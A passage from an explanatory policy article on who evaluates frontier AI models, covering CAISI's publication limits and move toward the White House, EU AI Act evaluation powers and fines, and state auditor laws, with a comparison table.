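A secret result has little value to most relying parties, even if the test was good. The benefits agency would never see the result. A foreign government would have to trust an American intelligence agency's word, and Hickok doubts that many would. In a treaty, the United States could use the benchmark to inform its own decisions about a rival's model, but it would have to reveal at least part of the benchmark to persuade anyone else.

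### CAISI's place in government

As a civilian agency, CAISI could previously share its findings with the public. Days after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the new process. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies spoke to the administration in support of CAISI.

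The halt was partial, since CAISI published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. If an agency publishes its findings about foreign models but keeps those about American ones private, a buyer comparing products will get a slanted picture even if every published report is accurate.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

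In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and it needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

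If CAISI's results reach the president faster, the government may make better decisions, but that influence doesn't make CAISI independent, and outsiders have less reason to believe what it publishes. CAISI's director in April was a former Anthropic researcher whom the White House asked to resign within days, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. No CAISI result is known to have been falsified, but a reader in another country, or at a company that competes with a favoured developer, can't easily rule out pressure on an evaluator whose managers can lose their jobs so quickly.

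Publication rules would help more than relocating CAISI. It could commit in advance to releasing at least an unclassified summary of every assessment by a fixed date. An official who wanted to suppress a result would then have to break a public rule, and the breach would be obvious.

### Audits and evaluations required by law

European law gives a public evaluator more power than any voluntary American arrangement does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, to check that a developer complies with the AI Act or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, compared with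 California's maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

The Commission both enforces the rules and carries out the evaluations, so the objection to the NSA's double role applies to it too, to some extent. But the AI Act is public, and a company can challenge a fine in court. The Commission's harder problem is hiring people skilled enough to use its access. According to NPR, the Act recommends that developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

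Some American states are turning to private auditors. Illinois will require safety audits from 2028. California is creating a registry of AI auditors under laws signed in October, and Crowell & Moring say the laws set up a process to validate those auditors. If California's criteria are strict, companies elsewhere could use the registry to choose auditors, and it could fill part of the gap that Desai found in the Accord. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

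| Arrangement | Who assesses | Must developers take part? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | US security agencies, with the NSA's director deciding | No | Ordered in June 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Organisations the developer chooses | No | Anthropic from September 2026, OpenAI from November |
| White House Accord | An external auditor the company hires | No | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
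| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Yes | Since August 2026 |
| Illinois law | Safety auditors | Yes | From 2028 |

The AI Act also covers foreign developers, because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market. The Commission could demand access to an American or Chinese model that European agencies buy, but it has no right to access a model that a foreign government keeps for its own use.
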